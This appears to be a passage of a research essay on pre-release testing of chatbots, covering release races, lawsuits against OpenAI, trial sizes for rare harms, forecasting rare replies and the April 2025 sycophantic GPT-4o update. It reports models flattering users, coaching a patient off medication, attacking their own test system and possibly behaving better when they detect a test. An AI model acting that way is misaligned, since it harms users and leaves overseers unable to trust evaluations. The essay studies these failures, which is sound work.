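Mowshowitz also distinguished open iteration from closed iteration, in which a company tries a system on a limited group. The company can be bolder with a limited group because it has better options if something goes wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model exposed failures that the company's evaluations had missed, so a company can learn from use without releasing a system to the public. But use by staff doesn't show how a system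 would affect isolated teenagers.

### A race between two companies

The safety argument does not explain why a company might skip a longer trial even if it saw the value of one. A simple example from game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, shows how this can happen. Suppose two firms have each finished a new chatbot, and each can either run a controlled trial on users first or release it at once. The payoffs below are invented and stand for the total value of each outcome to a firm, including profit, reputation and later trouble. Firm A's payoff is listed first.

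| | Firm B runs a trial | Firm B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A runs a trial | 5, 5 | 1, 7 |
| Firm A releases now | 7, 1 | 4, 4 |

Suppose two firms, A and B, each choose whether to release a system now or test it in a closed trial first. If B tests, A gets a payoff of 7 by releasing and 5 by testing. If B releases, A gets 4 by releasing and 1 by testing. A therefore does better by releasing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both release and get 4 each, though they would get 5 each if both tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even if neither firm is reckless or believes that trials are useless.

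Now suppose a firm that releases without a trial would have to pay 4 in liability, meaning compensation and penalties for harm.

| | Firm B runs a trial | Firm B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A runs a trial | 5, 5 | 1, 3 |
| Firm A releases now | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

If B tests, A now gets 5 by testing and 3 by releasing. If B releases, A gets 1 by testing and 0 by releasing. Testing is then the best choice for both firms, and each gets 5, which is more than the 4 it got without liability. Neither firm pays the penalty in this outcome.

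If the liability penalty is below 2, each firm still does best by releasing, and if it is above 3, each does best by testing. Between 2 and 3, each firm does best by matching its rival. At 2.5, for example, a firm gets 5 by testing and 4.5 by releasing if its rival tests, but 1 by testing and 1.5 by releasing if its rival releases. Both might test or both might release, depending on what each expects of the other, so a credible promise from one firm could be enough to change the result.

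These costs are averages over possible outcomes. A firm that expects a one in ten chance of paying 40 faces an average cost of 4. If the harm is hard to prove and the chance falls to one in a hundred, the payment would have to be 400 to have the same effect, nearly sixty times the most a firm can earn in this example. Liability is therefore likely to work better against harms that leave a clear record than against gradual dependence, where a lawyer must show that the chatbot caused the user's isolation, rather than that isolation led the user to the chatbot.

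Real firms also compete more than once. Suppose each firm tests until the other skips a trial, and from then on always releases at once. A firm that skips a trial gains 2 in that round (7 instead of 5) and then loses 1 in every later round (4 instead of 5). A firm will therefore keep testing if it values each round at least two-thirds as much as the one before. This could sustain testing without any law, but each firm would need a way to check that the other had run its trial, and a newcomer could upset the arrangement.

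### How well the example fits

The companies' safety policies address something close to the fear of ending up with the payoff of 1. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risk had really changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Anthropic's policy had included a similar provision. These provisions concern catastrophic risks, and they show that even a company's strictest commitments may depend partly on what its rivals do. OpenAI has no comparable commitment to run trials on users.

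Calls for everyone to slow down also fit the example, because a firm can want both firms to wait and still be unwilling to wait alone. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, publicly called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI had already asked in 2023 for effective global governance "so no one cuts corners to get ahead". In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI supported an organisation that would help the world take coordinated action, including slowing frontier development when needed. Such calls are weak evidence by themselves, since a company might also favour a joint slowdown to keep its lead. They also concern the most capable models in general and contain little about trials of how chatbots affect their users.

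Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI contains the most direct allegation of a race. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state's attorney general alleges that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 to the day before Google released an updated model, and evaluated GPT-4o for one week instead of the months it needed. No court has ruled on the allegation. If it is true, OpenAI gave up months of testing partly to get publicity a day before Google. Shorter testing times in general are consistent with a race, but automation could explain some of them.

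Releasing early can be very valuable to a company. Mowshowitz thinks ChatGPT's main effects were to set off a large increase in spending on AI, bring OpenAI money and attention, and help turn it into a product company. Idaho's attorney general alleges that OpenAI built "its early market advantage" partly by misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety, Common Dreams reports in *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*. In the example, gains like these are the difference between 5 and 7.

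Most of the cost of a trial is delay. Paying a few thousand trial participants for three months would be a small expense for a company of OpenAI's size, but delaying a model's release by three months could be a large one. OpenAI acknowledged in 2022 that more powerful systems will often take longer to evaluate, "foreclosing immediate opportunities for profit". Frequent updates make the problem worse. OpenAI made a major update to GPT-4o about every ten weeks in the model's first year, so a new version would usually have replaced the one being tested before a three-month trial ended.

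Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI delayed Astra and reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In the example without liability, however, no firm would hold back a model alone. These companies probably faced different payoffs, because a model that hacks into another company causes obvious harm that people can trace to its developer within days. The example works best for harms that are hard to trace.

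Safety work also sometimes attracts customers. As part of its safety research, OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, to follow users' intentions, and found that developers overwhelmingly preferred it to the original model. In the example, a benefit like this has the same effect as a penalty for not testing. But customers can reward only what they can notice, such as a model following instructions better. A user can't tell from an evening's conversation whether a chatbot will make them lonelier in a year.

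### What the lawsuits allege about testing

The example assumes that a firm can be held liable for releasing an untested system, and plaintiffs are now asking American courts to decide whether it can. OpenAI faces dozens of private lawsuits over suicides, mental health crises and violence, as well as suits by several states, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). The allegations described below are unproven.

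Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged their son's psychological dependence and then his suicide, and that OpenAI designed the product defectively, failed to warn users, and acted negligently. Harrison Dupré, in *After Their Son's Suicide, His Parents Were Horrified to Find His Conversations*, reports their claim that OpenAI knew the model presented safety risks and released it anyway to beat its competitors. This differs from a claim that the company failed to look for risks. Their complaint calls the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices".

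OpenAI has denied responsibility for the suicide of a 16-year-old whose parents sued the company. It confirmed that the chat logs were authentic but said they did not give the full context, according to Business Today's *Parents sue OpenAI after 16-year-old's suicide, say ChatGPT became his 'suicide coach'* (2025). A spokesperson said that ChatGPT directs people to crisis helplines, and that the company had learned that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. A defender of iterative deployment could cite this weakness as something learned from real use, while the parents' lawyers could argue that longer tests should have found it before the launch.

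In October 2026, Bowen Wan's parents sued OpenAI over her death. Wan had lived with epilepsy since she was 14. Her parents allege that GPT-4o drew up a schedule that took her off her seizure medication in about 25 days without a doctor's approval, and encouraged her to keep the plan from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the medical examiner recorded the cause of death as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy.

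The lawyers mainly argue that OpenAI left out a safeguard, rather than that it skipped a trial. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the public rulebook for how its models should behave, users cannot override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text. The parents argue that the company could have made its limits on medical advice equally strict, and that it "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". On this account, OpenAI chose not to do so and could have reconsidered at any time, with or without new evidence from users.

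An OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that Wan had used a model the company had since discontinued. OpenAI also said that its newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent help. That may well be true, and iterative deployment is meant to produce this kind of improvement. But it helps later users, after Wan had already been harmed.

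On 14 October 2026 eight states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states allege that OpenAI misled users into believing that ChatGPT had undergone adequate safety testing, while weakening its safeguards to increase revenue, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. Iowa's attorney general accuses the company of an "insatiable hunger to win the AI race" and of recklessly releasing unsafe models.

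OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that Pusateri admitted that no system is perfect and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-based protections. In August 2026, two months before the suits, OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Some of the allegations may concern faults that OpenAI has since reduced, but the states argue that the added safeguards do not show that the chatbot is safe enough.

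In these suits, the states want civil penalties, damages, and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. Recovering those profits would directly reduce the reward for releasing first. The amounts could be large, judging by a related case. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (2026) mentions a $16.7 billion settlement that followed a suit by three states against Facebook over social media addiction. That case also suggests that companies can pay for harms that develop slowly, although a payment many years after launch has a weaker effect on the people deciding whether to launch.

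The states rely heavily on consumer protection law, which deals with misleading claims. A company can reduce the risk of such a suit by testing more, so that its claims are true, or by claiming less. A state's win on these grounds would clearly encourage companies to be careful about calling a chatbot safe for teenagers, but it might not encourage them to test whether it is.

### The legal risk of finding out

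Liability can also discourage a company from studying its users. If it runs a study and finds that its chatbot makes some of them more isolated, lawyers can demand the results and use them to show that the company knew.

Company records already play a part in these cases. The 377 flagged messages in the Raine suit came from OpenAI's moderation system, which exists to protect users. In June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general began investigating OpenAI, and the company said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). The subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents, covers sycophancy, according to The Innovation Attorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. Researchers at the company who now measure how a flattering chatbot affects users would have to assume that state investigators may read their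 findings.

Another invented example shows when this risk is likely to matter. Suppose a company suspects its chatbot is harming some users, and a successful lawsuit would cost it 40. Without an internal study, the users' lawyers have a one in ten chance of winning, so doing nothing costs the company 4 on average. If it runs a study, confirms the harm and changes nothing, their chance rises to one in two and the average cost to 20. If it runs the study and fixes the problem, it loses 6 in revenue and, for simplicity, faces no risk of a suit. Doing nothing is cheapest, so the company does not find out whether its suspicion is right.

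The answer changes if courts treat a failure to investigate as a fault in itself. Suppose this raises the chance of losing without a study from one in ten to one in four. Doing nothing then costs 10 on average, compared with 6 for studying the problem and fixing it. A company therefore has a reason to investigate if it expects courts to ask what it should have known, and a reason not to if it expects them to ask only what it did know.

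American courts are still considering whether ChatGPT is a product, which would bring it under the ordinary law on defective products, or an interactive service that offers information, as Business Standard explains. Product manufacturers can generally be liable for dangers that reasonable testing would have revealed. If courts treat chatbots the same way, not knowing about a danger will protect AI companies much less.

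Outsiders can't easily tell whether fear of lawsuits has stopped any AI company from running a trial, because a study that nobody ran leaves no record. OpenAI still publishes some unflattering information that lawyers can quote, such as the 27% that an earlier version of GPT-5 scored on the company's tests for psychosis and mania. But it published that figure alongside a much better one for the new version, and the tests measured the model's replies rather than effects on users. A finding that the chatbot had made users more isolated would be much harder to publish, because a new version would not repair the harm already done to them.

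## Which harms can a closed test detect?

A company that accepted the legal risk and looked for harm before release would still have to decide how many people to test its system on, and for how long. It could easily find a fault that affects one user in ten. But many of the most serious harms affect far fewer people, and some take months to appear.

### How many testers it takes to see a rare harm

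Suppose *n* people try a chatbot and none is harmed. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally rule out any rate that would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, so a test of 1,000 people with no cases rules out only rates above about 0.3%. In a service with 1.2 billion weekly users, 0.3% is 3.6 million people.

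OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. If 1,000 similar users tested a chatbot for a week, there would be about a 50% chance (0.9993^1,000) that none of them showed such signs. A company would need about 4,300 testers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. At the same rate, about 840,000 of 1.2 billion weekly users would show such signs.

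A real test would probably do worse, because a company has good ethical reasons to exclude people with a history of psychosis from a test of an unproven product, and people in a crisis are unlikely to sign up. If the signs were half as common among testers as among the public, the company would need about 8,600 testers.

Someone also has to recognise the signs. Software that caught 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would be performing well for a subtle symptom. Among 100,000 people, 70 would be real cases. The software would flag 63 of them and about 1,000 people who were fine, so about 6% of the flagged people would have the symptom. Clinicians would have to read all the flagged conversations to find the real cases.

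### How many it takes to attribute the harm

A single case among the testers would tell the company very little, because some people develop psychosis without ever using a chatbot. To attribute cases to the chatbot, researchers need a comparison group, and enough people in both groups for the difference to stand out from chance. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

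Here *p*₁ is the rate without the chatbot and *p*₂ the rate with it. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% when the chatbot has no effect. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For a doubling from 0.07% to 0.14%, the formula gives about 33,600 people in each group, or 67,200 in all.

With groups of that size, researchers would expect about 24 cases without the chatbot and 47 with it, a gap of 23. Chance alone would typically move the difference between the groups by about 8 cases in either direction, and the formula requires a gap 2.8 times as large as that, or about 23 cases.

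When a small rate *p* doubles, the formula simplifies to about 24/*p* people per group. Seeing one case takes about 3/*p* people, so attributing a doubling to the chatbot takes roughly sixteen times as many people in total. Smaller effects require much larger trials. If a chatbot raised the rate of these signs by a tenth, from 0.07% to 0.077%, a trial would need about 2.35 million people in each group to detect it. Among 1.2 billion users, that increase would still mean 84,000 more people showing these signs each week.

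Common outcomes are much easier to study. A trial needs only about 1,100 people per group to detect a rise from 20% to 25%, and a large company could easily recruit that many before a release.

When a harm builds up steadily, a longer trial can also detect it with fewer people. Suppose 0.1% of people become isolated each week without a chatbot, and 0.2% do so with one. After four weeks the totals are 0.4% and 0.8%, and researchers would need about 5,900 people in each group to detect the difference. After a year the totals are about 5% and 10%, and 460 people in each group would be enough. This works only if the harm begins while the trial is running.

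Once a product is live, its developer has more than enough users for any of these calculations. One per cent of 1.2 billion users is 12 million people. A test on that scale exposes the public, so it is no longer closed.

### Forecasting rare replies from a small test

Engineers cannot hire a million testers, but they can have a model answer a very large number of prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), by a team mostly from Anthropic, presents a way to estimate how a model will behave over tens of thousands of prompts after testing it on a few hundred.

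An ordinary safety test records whether a model's single reply to a prompt was harmful. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the prompt's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the model would give a harmful reply if asked again. If a model refuses a request for a poison recipe 999 times and complies once, that probability is about 0.001, although a single attempt would almost certainly have looked safe. Engineers can estimate this probability by sampling many replies. They can also calculate the chance of one specific sentence directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each successive piece of text.

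A few prompts usually account for much of the risk, so the method focuses on the highest elicitation probabilities. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches. The most dangerous of 1,000 prompts should then have an elicitation probability near *Q*(1,000), and the most dangerous of 100,000 should have one near *Q*(100,000). Testers with only 1,000 prompts can estimate *Q*(1,000) but have to forecast *Q*(100,000).

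To do this, the researchers convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, using natural logarithms:

ψ = −log(−log *p*)

A higher probability always gives a higher score. A probability of one in a million scores about −2.6, one in a hundred scores −1.5, and one in two scores 0.4. The researchers chose this score because of a result in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For a wide range of distributions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues argue that these scores should follow the one called the Gumbel distribution, partly by analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training. If they are right, the share of prompts scoring above ψ, written *S*(ψ), follows a straight line at the high end once they take its logarithm:

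log *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

The slope *a* is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. The researchers find *a* and *b* by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test. They then extend the line to prompts rarer than any they tested. By definition, a share of 1/*n* of prompts scores above the level they want to forecast, which can be written *Q*ψ(*n*). The logarithm of 1/*n* is −log *n*, so:

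−log *n* = *aQ*ψ(*n*) + *b*

*Q*ψ(*n*) = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*

The published formula has log *n* − *b* where this one has log *n* + *b*. This appears to be a slip, because the preceding line in the paper and its appendix both lead to the plus sign. The last step turns the score back into a probability:

*Q*(*n*) = exp(−exp(−*Q*ψ(*n*)))

In an invented example, the ten highest scores from 1,000 prompts give *a* = −5 and *b* = −16.5. The forecast score for the worst of 1,000 prompts is then −1.92, a probability of about 0.0011, so that prompt would produce the harmful reply about once in 900 attempts. For the worst of 100,000 prompts, the score is −1.00 and the probability is about 0.066, or once in 15 attempts. With the minus sign, the formula would give the worst of the original 1,000 prompts a probability of 99%, which the test results would contradict.

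### How accurate the forecasts are

Jones and colleagues mainly tested the method on requests for dangerous information. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about chemical and biological substances. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 prompts were used to forecast the result for 90,000.

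The average error was much larger, at a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. Its forecasts were also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Forecasts that are too low matter more for safety, since they could lead a company to release a model that it should have fixed.

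The researchers also ran a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling whole replies and checking them for a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, they gave a model 100,000 different sets of background instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by only 0.05 on average, but a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may differ from what it would do in an open conversation.

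Small risks can also add up. If each of 10,000 prompts had a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, sending each prompt once would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one. A company that tested each prompt ten times would expect about ten harmful replies out of 100,000, and very probably no prompt would produce more than one, so none would stand out as dangerous. The model would still give harmful replies every day once millions of people were using it.

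The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same population. Developers can approximate this by taking prompts from past use or a small beta test. But attackers change tactics when a model refuses them, and ordinary users find new uses for a more capable model. Jones and colleagues did not study how accurate the forecasts remain when the prompts change. If people begin to confide in a model that earlier users treated as a search engine, forecasts based on the earlier prompts will be unreliable.

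Jones and colleagues also checked forecasts only for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase. They argue that this requires only slightly more extrapolation, because the line uses the logarithm of the number of prompts. That is reasonable if the line stays straight, but ten points are weak evidence that it will. In one experiment, the forecasts also tended to be somewhat too high, and the excess grew as they extrapolated further.

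Even a perfect forecast would cover only what the model writes. That is nearly enough for instructions on making a poison, because the reply itself is the problem. But emotional dependence may develop without any single harmful reply. A chatbot that tells a user once that it enjoyed their conversation has probably done no damage, but the same remark every evening for a year might contribute to dependence.

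### Tests that take account of the person

Some researchers have described or simulated users in closed tests, which lets them find faults that a test of isolated prompts would miss.

The safety of advice depends on who receives it. Kempermann and colleagues found that an AI judge gave the same answers lower safety scores once it knew the user's circumstances. To build the user profiles, they recruited people with postgraduate degrees and experience in healthcare or financial advice, who described imaginary clients at three levels of vulnerability. For the least vulnerable clients, the answers scored at least as well as they did for a generic user. For clients of medium vulnerability, health advice scored about a point lower on the seven-point scale, while financial advice scored about the same. Scores fell by two points only for the most vulnerable, such as someone with a low income, heavy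 debts and no one to turn to.

Real users may not fully close this gap by explaining their situation. Kempermann and colleagues tested this by adding one, three or five facts about the user to each question. The gap did not fully close with either the facts that professionals thought most important for safe advice or the facts that regular chatbot users said they would be most likely to mention. A tester therefore needs to give the evaluator a full profile of the user, and has to choose which of many possible profiles to include.

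Other researchers simulate the conversation as well as the person. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* started from 18 reported cases of serious harm, three each for addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. A model turned these into 2,160 scenarios with users of different ages, sexes and incomes. The simulated users got steadily worse, following the stages clinicians use to describe each condition. Four models answered them, and an AI judge rated about 140,000 of the replies. It judged that 53% made further harm less likely, 37% made it more likely and 10% made no difference.

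The 37% figure is worrying, but it does not mean that chatbots worsen 37% of real crises. The researchers built the scenarios from cases that had ended badly, and the judge rated each reply without seeing the earlier conversation, so it could have misread a reply that made sense in context. The results are more useful for finding weak points, such as the models' tendency to do worse with elderly users.

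A search for the worst case produces even higher figures. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) simulated 58 counselling clients and tested eight models as counsellors. If a conversation produced no significant harm, the software revised the client's approach and tried again, up to five times. It found a failure in 91% to 99.7% of cases, depending on the model. The threshold was fairly low, since a severity score of 2 out of 5 counted as a failure. The study shows that these failures exist and gives engineers examples to fix, but a search that retries until it finds a failure cannot measure how often failures occur in ordinary use.

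### Benchmarks for effects on people

Real messages make a test more realistic. For *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) searched more than a million messages that people had sent to ChatGPT and agreed to share for research. They looked for messages that might lead a chatbot to act like a human companion, flatter the user, or prolong a conversation for its own sake. They kept 322 real messages, added 647 that models had rewritten from real ones, and checked the replies of 26 models against a list of rules.

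Grok 4.7, released in September 2026, broke the rules in 13.8% of checks, compared with 19.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 28.6% for Claude Opus 5.5. The most common failures across all the models were not making clear to users that they were talking to an AI when they seemed to think otherwise, and presenting the chatbot as a substitute for human relationships. These failures occurred in 63% of the relevant checks. The rates are high partly because the researchers chose messages that had already caused at least one older model to fail.

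The results also show that companies can reduce these faults. The lowest rate of violations in the study fell from 27.2% for GPT-5.5 to 13.8% for Grok 4.7 in five months. More reasoning time did not help, and more capable models did not always do better. A company therefore has to measure these behaviours directly, and could do so in days, before every release.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest benchmark of this kind. It combines criteria from 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks into 809 measures of good or bad behaviour. Each measure has three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version, in which a model plays the user for up to six turns. Testing ten models produced 48,540 conversations. The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests but avoided the harmful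 behaviour in only 53.1%.

The models did worst on learning, where they avoided the harmful behaviour in only 16.3% of tests. In one conversation, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline. The model first prompted the student for ideas, but under pressure it wrote the statement, the outline and the whole essay, so a tester who read only the first reply would have passed it.

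The models scored better overall with teenagers than with adults, but worse on some measures. With teenagers, they were 26.7 percentage points less likely to suggest small steps the user could try alone, and 10 points more likely to claim to have thoughts or feelings about the user.

As in the other simulations, the figures depend on how hard the simulated users push. The researchers told the simulator to persist and change tactics, and their reviewers thought it put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71% of the conversations they sampled. Nineteen outside experts checked a sample of results, and their majority view matched the AI judge's 83.3% of the time. But on certain measures, pairs of experts rating the same conversation agreed only 44% to 73% of the time. Some of this disagreement is probably unavoidable, because people differ about when encouragement becomes flattery.

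These benchmarks weaken the argument that companies can learn about emotional and social risks only after release. A company could have discovered before launch that its model flatters users or claims to understand them better than their families do, though not how much damage this does. Huang and colleagues say that a broken rule marks a behaviour that earlier research links to risk, rather than a demonstrated harm.

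### What simulation cannot stand in for

A simulated user has no life outside the conversation for a chatbot to change. The researchers built the user's decline into the scenarios based on the 18 cases. They could therefore examine how chatbots respond to a person who is getting worse, but not whether the chatbot had caused the decline or whether a better reply would have stopped it.

Long conversations do not solve this problem by themselves. Xuan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Evaluation Requires a Design Science*, argue that a test with several turns is not interactive if the later messages are fixed in advance. This applies to the 229 longer conversations that Huang and colleagues also used. Each model received part of a real conversation and wrote the next reply, but the user's following message still answered what ChatGPT had originally said. A person who received a kinder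 or blunter reply might have written something different, or closed the app.

The simulated users in ImpactBench respond to what the model says, which is an improvement. But another language model plays them, and it may respond to flattery or pressure differently from a lonely sixteen-year-old. Researchers would have to compare simulated users with real people in the same situation to find out, so simulation can't fully replace studying people.

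Harm is also harder to detect in chatbots that remember their users. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, points out that most audits test a system with no memory of earlier conversations. A chatbot that has adapted to someone over a year may behave differently from the one that testers examined. Someone who at first likes a chatbot's personal remarks may also come to find them insulting. Cha argues that users and communities should help define harm as they continue to use a system.

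Listening to users would reveal many things that a simulation misses. But Cha focuses on harms that people can recognise and report, and someone who gradually becomes dependent on a chatbot may not notice. They may even describe the chatbot as the best thing in their life. Researchers would then need other evidence, such as how often the person sees friends.

### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply in 1% of real conversations, but detects four out of five test conversations and gives no harmful replies in those. Testers would measure a rate of 0.2%. Adding more test conversations would make this estimate more precise without correcting it, and forecasts based on it would be too low.

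The 2026 evidence on whether models behave better under observation is indirect and mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the test system in OpenAI's hacking test, which shows that a model can act on the test itself instead of the task, but this is cheating rather than better behavior under observation.

Benchmarks that mix real and artificial messages offer another clue, because models that recognised the artificial ones as tests and became more careful should break fewer rules on them. In the study by Huang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 did so, breaking rules in 26.5% of checks on rewritten messages and 33.5% on real ones, but GPT-4o broke more on rewritten messages, at 42.2% compared with 34.8%. The two sets covered different subjects, which could explain both results. People could not reliably tell which messages were real, so a model would have had few obvious cues.

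Archiwaranguprok and colleagues added typing errors and irregular capitals to simulated users' messages to make them look more human. This barely changed how often models failed, though the experiment was small. The result suggests that untidy typing alone does not make these models behave worse. A model might instead recognise a test from its plot, for example when a user presses the same point five times.

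Companies can check whether a model behaves differently in tests than in real use by comparing its behaviour before and after release. OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations were mostly close to what it saw after release, so the model probably behaved much the same in both settings for most of the behaviours OpenAI tracked. But companies can make this comparison only after the public has the model. It would also be less reliable for agents, because a person's files, accounts and colleagues are harder to reproduce than a chat.

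### Harms that depend on other people

Some harms appear only when many people use a system, or fall on people who do not use it. One student with a chatbot might gain an advantage over the rest of the class. If every student has one, the teacher may stop assigning essays, and everyone gets less practice at writing. A closed test with a few testers scattered across a country would not reproduce this, because their classmates would still be writing their own essays.

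A trial that measures only chatbot users would miss effects on other people, such as a friend who hears from a user less often. Researchers could give a system to some whole schools or towns and not to others, but they would need many places and a lot of time, and by then ordinary people would have the system. Closed tests can still help with part of the problem, as the survey on the credibility of GPT-2's text did, but they can't show how a country would react to millions of false news stories.

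The table below sorts the main kinds of harm by whether a closed test could detect them. It separates rare replies from rare effects on people because sampling a model's replies is far cheaper than recruiting testers.

| Kind of harm | Example | Could a closed test find it? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and immediate | A chatbot flatters users, or writes a student's essay when asked for help | Yes, with a few hundred well-chosen conversations | Experts disagree about what counts as a fault |
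| Rare harmful reply | Instructions for making a poison | Often, by repeated sampling and the forecasts of Jones and colleagues | Real prompts may differ from test prompts, and the model may recognise the test |
| Rare effect on a person | A psychotic episode | It could find replies that might contribute, but would rarely show that the chatbot caused an episode | Detecting a doubling from 0.07% takes about 33,600 people in each group |
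| Slow | Growing dependence, or losing touch with friends | It could find warning signs in replies, but the effect only if people took part for months | Simulated users have no lives to change, and a new model may replace the old one before the trial ends |
| Social | Schools stop setting essays, or a user's family is harmed | Mostly not | The harm depends on how many people use the system, and on people who never took part |

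## How did a harmful ChatGPT update pass its tests in April 2025?

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Flattery is one of the easier faults to find in a closed test. OpenAI then published an unusually frank account of the mistake, and New York Times reporters later interviewed more than 40 current and former employees about this and related problems.

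### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began sending the update to users on 24 April and finished on 25 April. Sam Altman announced that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". Staff spent the next two days watching how people used it and reading their feedback.

Users soon complained. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more worrying reports. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

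By Sunday OpenAI had decided something was wrong. Late that night engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This was quick because it required no retraining, but it changes a model's behaviour less than training does. On Monday 28 April the company began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Most users therefore had the faulty version for three or four days.

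### How the training went wrong

For this update, engineers added a reward signal to GPT-4o's training based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. A thumbs-down is often useful because it usually means something went wrong. But people tend to give a thumbs-up to replies that agree with them.

The update also changed the chatbot's memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

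Two harmless changes can combine badly, as an invented example shows. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering reply 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.7. At first only the primary signal counts. Engineers then consider making users' ratings 30% of the total score. They also consider improving the chatbot's memory, which would make its compliments more personal and raise users' rating of the flattering reply to 1.0.

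| Changes made | Score of honest reply | Score of flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Ratings added | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Memory improved | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Training still favours honesty with either change alone, but it favours flattery with both, and even a small advantage can alter a model's habits over many rounds of training. In the second row, the honest reply's lead has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.08, which is a warning, but engineers would notice it only if they were measuring flattery.

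OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed. Aidan McLaughlin, one of its model designers, also blamed the system prompt that launched with the update. The combination of changes explains how the fault arose, but not why testing missed it. OpenAI evaluated the finished model as a whole before releasing it, so its checks had a chance to find the problem.

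### What each check showed

OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. The version they released generally did well in offline evaluations, including those of its behaviour, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide whether to launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly checked whether the model would help with malicious requests, which doesn't cover praising a bad business plan.

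The A/B test results were also good. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies of this version, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it each day. By then the return rate had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

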